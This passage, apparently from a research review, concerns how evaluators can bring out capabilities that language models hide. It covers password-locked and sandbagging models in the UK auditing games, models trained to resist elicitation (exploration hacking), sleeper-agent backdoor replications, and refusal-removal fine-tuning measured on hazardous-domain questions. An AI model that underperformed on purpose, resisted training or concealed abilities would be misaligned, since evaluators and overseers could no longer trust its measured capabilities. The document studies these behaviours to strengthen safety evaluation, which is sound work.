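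| Demonstrations | MMLU (%) | WMDP (%) | ARC-Challenge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 30.3 | 17.8 |
| 4 | 63.6 ± 19.3 | 54.8 ± 14.5 | 77.0 ± 32.4 |
| 8 | 66.0 ± 13.1 | 59.5 ± 6.0 | 79.4 ± 25.0 |
| 16 | 73.8 ± 2.0 | 64.1 ± 0.9 | 91.8 ± 1.0 |

A mean of 77 with a standard deviation of 32 points is what four runs at about 91% and one at about 19%, roughly where the model started, would produce. The MMLU and WMDP figures for four demonstrations fit the same pattern. So four demonstrations probably worked almost completely in most runs and not at all in one. A team that trained only once and got the failed run would have reported that fine-tuning uncovered no hidden capability. Training several times and reporting the best run takes little effort and makes this mistake less likely.

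Sixteen demonstrations were enough here on multiple-choice questions, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds. The models here were larger and newer, and they underperformed because of an instruction in the prompt, which is presumably easier to override than behavior trained into the weights.

Fine-tuning can also damage the model. *Supervised fine tuning as a method for training based AI* reports that 10 to 100 correct samples almost stopped deliberate wrong answers on hard mathematics, but damage from the training limited the recovery of performance to between 50% and 90%.

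### Weak demonstrators hold the score down

Greenblatt and colleagues repeated their experiments with demonstrations from Llama-7B, an older and weaker model that made many mistakes. The locked models ended up better than Llama-7B, probably because they could not fully learn to reproduce its errors. But they often scored far below what they achieved with the password, and more demonstrations did not close the gap. This is expected, since the training rewards a model for imitating the demonstrator, including its mistakes.

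This is the most troubling result in the study for anyone estimating a ceiling, because an evaluator who plots the score against the number of demonstrations would see the curve flatten and could easily conclude that the model had reached its limit. Greenblatt and colleagues point to a real case from 2024, when Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. If the earlier version was much worse at those tasks, the training may have lowered Claude 3's performance towards that of the earlier version.

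Even correct demonstrations can fail to bring out a model's full hidden capability. On the task of explaining faulty programs, fine-tuning on reference explanations left the model well below its hidden ability. The researchers had built up that ability with reinforcement learning, which had made the model better than imitating the reference explanations could. Fine-tuning on samples from the strong version of the model itself closed the gap. A real evaluator doesn't have those samples, because producing them requires the ability the evaluator is looking for.

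Checking the demonstrations may help a good deal. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) reports supervised training of locked Qwen3-14B models on filtered coding answers from the much smaller Qwen3-4B. A weakly locked model returned to its full level within about 80 training steps, and a strongly locked one, on which reinforcement learning had failed, did so within about 100. If the filter removed wrong answers, as such filters usually do, then a weak model can supply the demonstrations as long as somebody can tell which of its answers are right. The comparison with Llama-7B is loose, since the models and tasks differ, but it suggests that an evaluator with a limited budget should spend some of it on checking answers before collecting more.

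### Harder locks, and an unsettled ranking of methods

Password-locked models may be too easy a target. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) built a tougher variety using a technique called circuit-breaking. They then tried to recover the hidden ability by prompting, fine-tuning, and activation steering (altering the model's internal signals while it runs). On multiple-choice questions, prompting worked on both the ordinary and the tougher models, and steering failed. On code, only fine-tuning worked on the tougher models. Combining methods seemed to help. Hofstätter and colleagues advise evaluators to fine-tune whenever they can.

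Two papers from 2026 complicate that ranking. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* reports that a better-targeted form of steering matched fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions in eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The same method also recovered hidden coding ability in three models specialised for code. Steering's earlier failure was therefore due at least partly to how the researchers applied it.

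Niyigaba and colleagues tested the kinds of model that Hofstätter and colleagues had built, and found that fine-tuning could do worse than prompting. On two ordinary password-locked models, full fine-tuning on a small number of correct answers reached only 28% and 18%, while putting five solved examples in the prompt, with no training, reached 58% and 51%. On one of the tougher models, full fine-tuning did better, reaching 58% compared with 27% for five examples. Greenblatt and colleagues' results would predict that fine-tuning on a few multiple-choice answers works poorly, so these numbers give little reason to abandon fine-tuning, but good reason to use prompting as well. Evaluators can try every method and report the highest score, since they can't be sure in advance which method will produce it.

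### The UK auditing games

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which models were hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested evaluators who did not know this. The UK's AI Security Institute ran the study with collaborators at the research group FAR.AI and at Anthropic. A red team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, were sandbaggers, meaning that they underperformed on at least one test unless the prompt contained a trigger. A blue team had to distinguish them from the other three, which were benign.

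Cedar held back on most of the tests. Oak held back only on capture-the-flag challenges, the hacking puzzles that OpenAI also used on gpt-oss. The other tests covered general reasoning, coding, hard science questions and tic-tac-toe.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could study the models in any way except training them. It classified one of the five models correctly. Its report named Cedar, a sandbagger, as the only model the team was confident should be deployed. In the second phase, the team had 80 more person-hours and could fine-tune each model on up to sixteen demonstrations per test. The limit represented the cost of having people write demonstrations, although a stronger Claude model wrote the ones used here. The team chose to use only one demonstration per test, hoping this would bring out a sandbagger's hidden capability without improving a benign model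 much.

| Training | Cedar (held back on most tests) | Oak (held back on hacking puzzles only) | Benign models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct demonstration of the test itself | full recovery | full recovery | sometimes improved |
| One correct demonstration of a different test | large gains in most cases | almost no gain on the puzzles | sometimes improved |
| Anti-refusal training | no gain | no gain | no gain |

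One correct demonstration of the right task was enough to bring out the hidden capability in both sandbagging models, though for Oak this was found only after the game. During the game, the blue team ran out of time before it could train any model on the hacking puzzles, which take more work to set up because they require tool use. It trained Oak on reasoning and coding instead and saw no improvement on the puzzles. The team then lowered its estimate of the chance that Oak was sandbagging on the puzzles from 75% to 45% and cleared the model, so fine-tuning on the wrong tasks made its estimate less accurate.

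Cedar's hidden capabilities were much easier to bring out. A single demonstration of a science question raised its score on the hacking puzzles by 17 points and its score at tic-tac-toe by 41 points, to 100%. Tic-tac-toe was the only test whose demonstration brought no significant gains on the others.

Anti-refusal training did not help with any model. It cut refusals almost to zero, but scores on most tests fell. Some earlier studies, including *The Elicitation Game*, had brought out hidden capabilities this way, but Taylor and colleagues note that those studies often used training data much closer to the test. Much recent testing of open-weight models stops once the refusals are gone, even though a model can still be underperforming at that point.

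Even with training allowed, the blue team classified only two of the five models correctly. Lack of time largely explains why it misclassified Oak and a benign model that it never trained. The third model it got wrong was also benign, but gained 10 points on science questions from a single demonstration, which looked just like sandbagging. In tests after the game, most models rose to nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe, because the opponent always plays the same way and one demonstration contains a winning sequence of moves. It was harder to tell a sandbagger from a model that nobody had prompted well enough than to get the full performance out of both.

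For a worst-case estimate, it doesn't matter whether the lower score came from deception or from a clumsy prompt, because the most the model can do is the same either way. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers routinely train models on the task itself, without first trying to prove that a model is sandbagging.

Oak also shows that the password doesn't always bring out a model's best score. The password raised Oak's score on the hacking puzzles by 13 points, but one demonstration raised it by about 35, a recovery of roughly 270% by the formula above. Either the demonstration taught Oak something new or the password had never brought out everything Oak could do. Either way, an evaluator who treated the password score as the ceiling would have set the ceiling more than 20 points too low.

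The evidence is limited in some ways. The final game had only two sandbaggers, both built from the same Llama model, and one blue team. All the tests had clear right answers, and Taylor and colleagues doubt that anyone could write even one good demonstration for open-ended work such as research. They also warn that imitating another model's answers may disrupt how a reasoning model thinks.

### Two conditions for trusting the training

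The contrast between Cedar and Oak fits the conditions that Josh Clymer set in his essay for Redwood Research. A model that would hold back on the test must also hold back on the training tasks, and training must penalize and remove the habit on those tasks.

Cedar held back on nearly every task, so nearly any training task met the condition. Oak already answered reasoning and coding questions about as well as it could, so training on those questions had no underperformance to correct and left its underperformance elsewhere unchanged. The same condition explains why training carried over between subjects so well for Greenblatt and colleagues. Their models were locked in the subject that supplied the demonstrations as well as in the others, even when the passwords differed. Carry-over between subjects is therefore good evidence about a model that underperforms broadly, but almost no evidence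 about one that underperforms selectively.

Splitting the tasks at random into a training half and a test half doesn't fix this. Clymer imagines a developer with ten dangerous tasks who trains the model on five and tests it on the other five. If the model holds back on only one of the ten, such as secretly colluding with other AI systems, that task may well land in the test half. Developers also have a reason to keep the halves separate, since training on a test task may teach the skill instead of revealing it. Training on tasks more like the test tasks is more likely to expose underperformance, but it also increases this risk.

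Clymer thinks selective sandbagging is risky for a model, because one unexpectedly bad score among good ones looks suspicious. The blue team did suspect Oak at first, and on the right task, but it also suspected all three benign models, so its suspicion was weak evidence against Oak.

Clymer suggests that a model could in principle imitate faithfully during supervised training and still underperform whenever it writes for itself, a subtler possibility that the games did not test. In training the model learns to continue somebody else's words, while in the test it continues its own, and models can often tell the two apart. Developers could make this harder by splicing human text into the model's answers at irregular points. They could also switch to reinforcement learning, which has its own weaknesses.

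In the Llama-7B experiments, training did not penalize a model for holding back on problems that Llama-7B, the demonstrator, also got wrong. Clymer worries that human demonstrators will be in the same position once models surpass them. He thinks this may be some way off for most tasks, because a person can spend a week preparing a demonstration of something that a model does in five minutes. But models may already do best with methods that no human would demonstrate, so training them to work like people could make them worse. On RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, models checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did.

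Clymer expects that training against sandbagging will usually remove it, and quickly, because "do not sandbag" is as simple a rule as "do not refuse", which models learn from very few examples. The one-demonstration results support this, although an occasional run fails. He is less confident about a model that underperforms very rarely, since that behavior would have little effect on the training signal. A model might also interfere with its own training, but he considers this speculative and thinks it would require very advanced abilities.

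A model can be trained to resist small amounts of further training. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) trained one in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, though it gave way under larger amounts. They argue that success on an easily unlocked model is weak evidence of success on a stronger one.

### Why a planted ability may be easier to find

Almost all of the encouraging results come from abilities that researchers hid on purpose. Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons to expect natural cases to be harder. A password lock is a simple rule, and undoing it may take only a small change to the model. A real model could underperform for complicated reasons that vary with the context. The researchers had also trained their models to do the hidden task well, either shortly before locking them or at the same time, so good answers were still easy to bring out.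 An ability that a model learned incidentally during pre-training, and that nobody has ever used, may be much harder to bring out.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) makes a similar point about facts that researchers train a model to conceal. Those secrets came from a single fine-tuning run, and secrets that arise over a long and varied training process may be spread more widely through the network and harder to draw out. Among the experiments above, only those on toy models locked from scratch give direct evidence of this, and those models did need more data.

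Clymer is more optimistic. If training penalises underperformance and a simple change removes it, then how the model came to underperform shouldn't matter much, and a handful of varied test cases that all behave as predicted would be fairly strong support. But test cases can be inconsistent. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes an attempt to repeat a well-known experiment on planted bad behaviour. Whether training removed the behaviour depended on which model the researchers used and on technical details of how they had planted it, and some effects were the opposite of those in the original study. The planted behaviour was different from hiding an ability, but these results cast doubt on a general rule drawn from a few planted cases.

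Greenblatt and colleagues regard their results as more informative about deliberate sandbagging than about ordinary failures to bring out a model's best work. This makes the one-demonstration finding hard to apply to a model like gpt-oss, whose weakness at debugging laboratory protocols was probably not deliberate. If gpt-oss had unused ability there, it was more likely unpractised than deliberately hidden, and these experiments don't show how many demonstrations would bring out unpractised ability.

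Developers can still plant hidden abilities in a model to check whether their own evaluators are competent. A team that fails to recover one learns that its methods can miss an ability the model has. But researchers can hide only abilities they already know how to produce, because they need the model's score with the password for comparison. The test therefore can't include abilities that nobody has yet brought out of any model.

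## When does reinforcement learning recover more, and when does it fail?

Reinforcement learning (RL) avoids the main weakness of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) because it doesn't need good demonstrations. It works well when the model already succeeds sometimes. If the model almost never succeeds, RL has very little to reinforce, and the model's score can stay flat even if it has the ability.

### Learning from scored attempts

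Feng, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Token Buncher*, describe one round of RL in four steps.

1. The model writes several answers to each question, with some randomness so that the answers differ.
2. A grader scores each answer. The grader can be an answer key, a set of software tests, another model or a person.
3. The training software compares each score with a baseline, such as the average score for that question. The difference is called the answer's advantage.
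4. The software adjusts the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative advantage become less likely.

The next round of RL starts from the adjusted model, so the answers the model learns from can improve as it does. RL has no demonstrator whose mistakes limit the model, as Llama-7B's mistakes did in supervised training.

Reinforcement learning (RL) suits tasks where checking is much easier than doing. A grader can check a program by running tests on it. In the hacking puzzles that OpenAI used to train gpt-oss with RL, finding the hidden text proves that the break-in worked, so the grader doesn't need to know how to break in.

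The experiments below use three methods. The simplest is expert iteration, in which the model answers many questions, the researchers train it on the best answers as if they were demonstrations, and the process repeats. Greenblatt and colleagues ran 50 rounds, and in each one the model wrote 640 answers and trained on the best 64.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on pairs of its own answers to a question, making the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. Greenblatt and colleagues also ran an iterated form, in which the improved model writes new pairs for each round.

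Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares a larger group of answers to the same question. If answer i scores r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores.

Suppose the model attempts a problem 16 times, scoring 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. If one attempt succeeds, it gets an advantage of about 3.9 and each failure gets about −0.26, so a rare success has a strong effect on the weights. If eight attempts succeed, each success gets an advantage of 1 and each failure gets −1.

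If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls these "zero-advantage groups" and points out that a model therefore learns least from the problems it most needs to learn from.

### The cost of rare successes

Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and let G be the number of attempts in a group. All G attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^G, and all succeed with probability p^G. The share of groups that carry a learning signal is therefore

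1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G.

The table shows this calculation for groups of 16. The last column shows the average number of attempts the model needs to produce one useful group, which is 16 divided by the share.

| Chance of success per attempt | Groups with a signal | Attempts per useful group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 81% | 20 |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 108 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | about 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0016% | about 1,000,000 |

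When p is small, larger groups don't reduce the number of attempts the evaluator needs per useful group, which stays close to 1/p. Doubling the group size G roughly doubles the share of groups that are useful, but each group also takes twice as many attempts.

Suppose a training run needs 1,000 useful groups and each attempt costs one cent of computing (both figures are invented). The attempts would cost about $200 at a success rate of 1 in 10, about $10,000 at 1 in 1,000, and about $10 million at 1 in 1,000,000. The last figure is more than the seven-figure budget of OpenAI's assumed attacker. An attempt at a long hacking task might cost a dollar instead of a cent, which would raise the cost at 1 in 1,000 to $1 million.

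These calculations describe how hard it is to get started. They treat every problem as equally difficult and p as fixed, but p rises once training begins to work, and practice on easier problems may raise it on harder ones. An evaluator who stops before the first successes have had any effect will still see a flat curve, just like that of a model that lacks the ability altogether.

The other two methods have the same problem. DPO gets no training signal from a pair with equal scores, so the formula above with G = 2 gives its share of useful pairs. Expert iteration can be worse, because it can train the model on wrong answers. At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, about half of all rounds of 640 answers would contain no correct answer, and since Greenblatt and colleagues broke ties at random, the model would then train on 64 wrong ones.

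One remedy is partial credit. If the grader scores how close each attempt came, sixteen failures can still receive different scores. Greenblatt and colleagues found that partial credit sped up training slightly. For code, though, another model assigned the scores, and training on them eventually made the programs worse because the highest-rated answers weren't always correct.

A few demonstrations are often a better remedy. If they raise the success rate from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100, the $10 million bill in the example falls to about $1,100. The demonstrations only need to make success common enough for RL to bring out the rest of the ability.

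In OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, every model scored zero on all five simulated networks when given no hints. If OpenAI had trained on those networks and rewarded only complete break-ins, RL would probably have had no successes to reinforce. OpenAI sensibly trained on puzzles that the model could sometimes solve, but this left open how well practice on puzzles carries over to networks.

### What RL recovered from password-locked models

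Greenblatt and colleagues ran RL on the same kind of password-locked models they had unlocked with demonstrations. The models began by imitating a much weaker model, Pythia-1B, and received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Expert iteration and iterated DPO recovered most of the hidden performance on writing code and explaining faulty programs. The result on explanations is encouraging because supervised training on reference explanations had left the model well short of its hidden ability. Feedback from a grader that could distinguish good explanations from bad ones was enough to recover more of that ability.

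On mathematics, neither method recovered most of the hidden performance. Pythia-1B is very bad at competition mathematics, so a model imitating it rarely produced a correct solution to reinforce. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried the extreme case of a model locked to produce random text, and RL recovered almost nothing, as expected. A single demonstration had recovered most of the mathematics model's ability, so an evaluator who used only RL would have wrongly concluded that the model was poor at mathematics.

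RL often reached a high score in fewer steps when Greenblatt and colleagues first fine-tuned locked models on a small number of answers from Pythia-7B, a better but still mediocre model. This supervised stage had to be short, and the best time to stop it was earlier than one would choose from the model's test scores. The researchers don't explain why, but one plausible reason is that a model trained for too long on a few answers starts to repeat them, which leaves less variety for RL to reinforce.

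Poor demonstrations are therefore more useful than the supervised results alone suggest. Training on them can leave the model performing below its true capability, but it may raise the success rate enough for RL to recover the rest. An evaluator without a first-rate expert can still recover much of that capability with a mediocre expert and a reliable grader.

Two details make the results less reassuring for a real evaluation. The weak behaviour was partly artificial, because the researchers had trained the weak model to imitate the strong one before the locked model copied it. They note that this left some signal for RL to find, which a real model might not provide. They also struggled to get PPO, an older and widely used RL method, to work. If experienced researchers can struggle with a standard method on a small model, a failed run at a less practised company is only weak evidence that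 a model lacks a capability.

A model may also avoid the successes that RL would reinforce. *Exploration Hacking* reports that models trained to resist RL-based elicitation succeeded, and that supervised fine-tuning then recovered the ability. A lack of improvement under RL is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks an ability, unless the evaluators have also tried fine-tuning it on demonstrations.

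### Does RL add abilities or make existing ones reliable?

If RL only reinforces successes that the model already produces, it may never teach the model anything new. Researchers have argued about this since 2025, mostly using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 measures how reliable the model is, while pass@k with k in the hundreds shows roughly which problems it can solve at all.

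RL can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. For example, a test might have two problems, each of which the original model solves 1% of the time, so its pass@1 is 1% and its pass@256 is about 92%. If RL raises the success rate on one problem to 50% and lowers it on the other to zero, pass@1 rises to 25% but pass@256 falls to 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern across mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. Models trained with RL did better with one or a few attempts, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. On a set of hard competition problems, the original model could also solve almost every problem that the trained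 model could.

Lucky guessing doesn't explain the result, although a model with hundreds of attempts could guess some answers correctly. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in one set, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems that the original model had solved.

They also compared six RL algorithms. With each one, the trained model's score on one attempt was more than 40 points below the original model's score with 256 attempts, and this gap varied by little more than a point across the algorithms. For someone estimating a ceiling, the size of the gap matters more than the dispute about new abilities, because standard RL left a great deal of existing ability unreliable, and switching algorithms would have revealed little of it.

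Later work found similar patterns. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that RL on a 14-billion-parameter model raised pass@1 by 2.1 points while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the original model already solved these problems on about 24% of attempts, so they were unlikely to reveal new abilities. That paper also concludes that sufficiently long RL can modestly improve reasoning.

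*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites a proof by Davis and Recht that algorithms of this family make no progress if the original model cannot produce any correct answer. The proof is sound but seldom applies to real models, whose chance of success is rarely exactly zero. Yue and colleagues concede that even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution. In practice, progress depends on how small the model's chance of success is and how many attempts somebody can pay for.

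The best evidence on the other side comes from models that use tools. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model to answer questions by searching a set of documents, one with SFT and the other with RL, using the same 200 problems. The hardest questions required two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. They then gave each model 64 attempts at each test question.

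| Questions solved at least once, out of 100 | Original | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Two searches in sequence | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the sequential questions, the RL model solved five that the original model had never solved, and failed one that the original had solved. If training made no difference, a split at least that lopsided would happen by chance about one time in five, so this is weak evidence of a new ability. The evidence that RL did better than SFT is stronger. The RL model solved nine questions that the SFT model could not, and the SFT model solved one that the RL model could not, a split that would happen by chance about one time in fifty.

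Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL teaches new capabilities on tasks of this kind, but they also find that it shifts the model towards search strategies it already had, and that most of the improvement comes from the model making better use of what it finds. Whether that counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition, but a model that fails 64 times and then learns to combine its existing skills is more dangerous than it was.

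*KARL* (2026) reports a larger effect for another search agent. After three rounds of RL, the trained model's best result from two attempts was better than the original's best from sixteen. But sixteen attempts are too few to show whether the original would catch up with more. In mathematics, RL-trained models have led at sixteen attempts and lost their lead as the number of attempts grew.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), RL nearly doubled a small model's pass@1 on 120 competition problems, from 10.0% to 19.3%. The trained model was still 8.6 points ahead of the original at 64 attempts per problem, but at 256 attempts the two were about level, at 61.4% and 61.6%.

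They then let the original model write almost everything, and used the trained model's choice only where the two models preferred different next words or word fragments. These substitutions made up about 4% of the text but recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1. Forcing the original model to begin its answer with "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35% of the gain without any training. So a small change to the prompt could produce a good part of what looked like improved reasoning, but the larger part came from later choices that the researchers could not reproduce with any simple rule they tried.

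The hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems at 256 attempts, significantly more than the trained model. Its lead over the original was similar but could have been due to chance. Zhang and colleagues caution that the result doesn't prove that RL creates new lines of reasoning, and that no finite number of attempts can reveal everything a model can produce. Still, an evaluator who tested only the trained model would have underestimated what anyone with both sets of weights could achieve by about six percentage points.

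### Adding demonstrations changes the answer

Both sides of the dispute agree more about the effects of letting the model also learn from an outside source. Yue and colleagues tested a model that had trained on long worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. The trained model solved more problems than the original at every number of attempts, so training had expanded the range of problems it could solve as well as making it more reliable. Outside demonstrations don't always help, however. In the search experiment, they came from the dataset's notes on which passages mattered, and after learning to copy them, the model failed seven sequential questions it had previously solved and solved only three it had previously failed.

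Cai and colleagues combined the two approaches in five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem to find problems at or just beyond its limit, showed it worked solutions to about twenty of them, and then ran RL. They did this three times. Plain RL lowered the average pass@256 by 0.5 points compared with the original models, while the combined method raised it by 9.8 points.

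The original models had left 538 test problems unsolved across the five sets of results, and 226 of these became solvable. Afterwards, 350 problems were unsolved, so the models had also lost the ability to solve 38 that they could solve before. Results also varied widely around the averages. Plain RL raised one model's pass@256 on a set of thirty competition problems from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly more than the combined method did, but cut another model's pass@256 on an easier test from 73.6% to 55.4%.

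Together, these papers make it likely that short RL runs on mathematics mostly make existing abilities reliable. The evidence that RL creates new abilities is stronger for tasks with several dependent steps, but it comes from few problems and few attempts. Most of the models have 32 billion parameters or fewer, and the runs are small by the standards of a leading developer, so these results don't show a limit on what RL can do at scale.

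Even when reinforcement learning only makes an existing ability more reliable, that change can account for most of the danger in a worst-case estimate. An attacker who can check answers easily, as in much of hacking, can take a model that succeeds once in 256 attempts and run it 256 times. But an amateur working at a laboratory bench can't try 256 protocols to see which one works. For that person, a model whose success rate rises from 1% to 50% goes from useless to useful, even though it can't solve any new problems.

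How evaluators count attempts therefore affects what they find. On professional hacking challenges, for instance, OpenAI counts a challenge as solved if any of twelve attempts succeeds, which can hide part of a gain in reliability. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the gain was still easy to see at sixteen attempts, so this probably isn't the only reason gpt-oss improved so little. Reporting both single-attempt and many-attempt scores for the original and trained models would remove the doubt with little extra effort.

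### What SFT and RL cost

Feng and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the effort SFT and RL require, in a paper mainly about defending models against harmful fine-tuning. They used each method to remove the refusals from three small open-weight models, with the same harmful questions and the same two chips. They then tested the fine-tuned models on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and hacking, reworded as openly malicious requests, so the test measured both whether a model would comply and whether it could answer. The table gives the best of three SFT runs on that test, and each version's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to check whether fine-tuning had damaged the model.

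| | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours, SFT | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.83 |
| GPU-hours, RL | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.83 |
| Hazardous questions, before training | 16.5% | 15.0% | 14.6% |
| Hazardous questions, best SFT run | 42.3% | 52.1% | 29.8% |
| Hazardous questions, RL | 50.0% | 65.3% | 50.1% |
| School mathematics, before training | 81.0% | 89.4% | 73.0% |
| School mathematics, same SFT run | 36.4% | 33.2% | 74.2% |
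| School mathematics, RL | 78.8% | 89.2% | 75.0% |

RL took at most a third more compute than SFT and scored 8 to 20 points higher on the hazardous questions. In the two Qwen models, the most effective SFT run also severely damaged the model's arithmetic, while RL left it almost intact. An evaluator who used SFT alone would have underestimated the capabilities of all three models. By contrast, Feng and colleagues estimate that building a compliant model by instruction-tuning an unaligned one takes 500 to 2,560 GPU-hours, so an attacker would start from the finished model.

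The comparison probably overstates RL's advantage over SFT. The SFT models had to imitate the answers in a public dataset, and better answers might have closed much of the gap. RL also had plenty of harmful answers to reinforce from the first round, because the models already gave them to between 6% and 22% of the test requests before fine-tuning. The near-equal cost applies to removing refusals and wouldn't hold for a task that the model solves once in 100,000 attempts.

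GPU-hours also leave out human work, which differs a good deal between the methods. In the search experiment, the SFT model trained on 200 demonstrations, while the RL model made roughly 16,000 attempts at the same 200 problems. Greenblatt and colleagues needed only one demonstration to recover most of the hidden ability in code, but their RL runs used 26,000 to 32,000 scored answers. Software can test that many programs for very little money. A virologist grading 32,000 answers at five minutes each would need about 2,700 hours, well over a year of full-time work. For a task like that, it is usually cheaper to pay the virologist for a few good demonstrations first and save the grading for answers that have some chance of being right.

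## Did the training reveal a capability or teach it?

When fine-tuning raises a model's score, the training may have revealed an ability that the model already had, or it may have taught a new one. On ordinary benchmarks, researchers can often tell which by measuring how much information the training had to add. Revealing takes very little, sometimes a few bits. The measurements are good at showing that an ability is cheap to bring out, but much worse at showing that it is expensive, which is what a ceiling requires. (Papers on this question often use the word "elicitation" for revealing only.)

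### Why the difference changes the budget

Suppose evaluators fine-tune a model on 500 worked examples and its score on a virology test rises from 44% to 58%. If the examples revealed an ability the model already had, most of the rise probably came from the first few dozen, and an attacker with 50,000 examples would reach about the same score. In that case, 500 examples were enough, and m, the most an attacker could add to the evaluators' score, is small. If the examples taught the model things it didn't know, the attacker's other 49,500 would probably teach it more, and the score would keep rising. The evaluators would then need as much data as the attacker, or a good reason to think that nobody could collect that much.

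The answer also affects who the attacker could be. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, argue that people with limited resources may be able to bring out an ability the model already has, whereas the barrier to teaching it a new one is higher and more predictable. The barrier is surely higher, but "more predictable" seems optimistic, because its height depends on how much data attackers can find, which developers don't know.

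Early evidence suggested that fine-tuning mostly reveals capabilities rather than teaching them. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) examined the internals of models in controlled experiments and found that fine-tuning changed existing abilities only slightly. When an ability seemed to have disappeared, a little more training brought it back.

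Whether a model "already has" an ability depends partly on how hard someone looks for it. A language model could in principle produce almost any answer, so Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, ask what it can produce within a finite budget of attempts, search and training. They say training reveals a capability when it makes behaviour already achievable within that budget more common, and creates one when it makes new behaviour achievable within it.

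Before fine-tuning, a model might solve a task once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who samples 100 answers at that point has a 90% chance of seeing no success, and would conclude that the training taught the skill if the model succeeds afterward. An attacker who samples 10,000 answers would almost certainly see a success without any further training. Li and Liu also warn that neither a higher score nor the choice between supervised and reinforcement learning settles whether training revealed a capability or taught it.

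### How few parameters are enough?

One way to tell whether training revealed a capability or taught it is to train so few parameters (weights) that they can store almost nothing new. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), Elizabeth Donoway and colleagues trained only a few randomly chosen parameters. At 16 bits each, a hundred parameters hold at most 1,600 bits, about as much as 200 characters of plain text. That is far too little to hold a course in arithmetic, so if changing them produces a large gain, most of the ability must have been in the model already.

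Recovery here is the share of the gap between the untrained score and the score after full fine-tuning, which trains every parameter.

Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95% of it. This pattern held across tasks, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models, and also when the models had more computing power for answering.

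A logistic curve, which is S-shaped, fits the relationship. With the number of parameters on a logarithmic scale, a standard way to write such a curve is

R(n) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(log₁₀ n − log₁₀ n₅₀))).

R(n) is the fraction of the gap recovered by training n parameters, n₅₀ is the number of parameters that recovers half the gap, and k sets how steeply recovery rises with each tenfold increase in n. If 100 parameters recover half the gap and 10,000 recover 95%, k is about 1.47. The curve then gives 19% for 10 parameters and 81% for 1,000. Recovering 99% would take about 130,000 parameters, thirteen times as many as recovering 95%.

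The curve levels off at 1 because the researchers define full fine-tuning as complete recovery, so the plateau doesn't show that full fine-tuning brought out everything the model could do. With poor demonstrations, the curve could still level off at 1, but the performance gap being recovered would be smaller.

The parameter counts are also upper bounds on the minimum, because a better method might need fewer. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) show how much the method matters in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning raised its score from 76% to 91% with 13 trained parameters and to 95% with 120. Supervised fine-tuning of the same numbers of parameters reached only 83% and 84%.

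Their explanation is that a demonstration mixes the method of solution with incidental wording, and the model has to learn both because nothing marks which part matters. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt, but that bit is about the task. An evaluator who had tried only supervised training with so few parameters might have concluded that the model still needed to be taught, when it already had most of the ability.

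Some of that gain may come from the test set-up. Elsewhere in the paper, the same model scores 88.2% on the same test before this training, a figure Morris and colleagues took from other researchers. From that baseline, training 13 parameters on harder problems added less than four points.

The paper's results on six mathematics tests, most of them harder, give a fuller picture. The table shows recovery calculated from the average scores.

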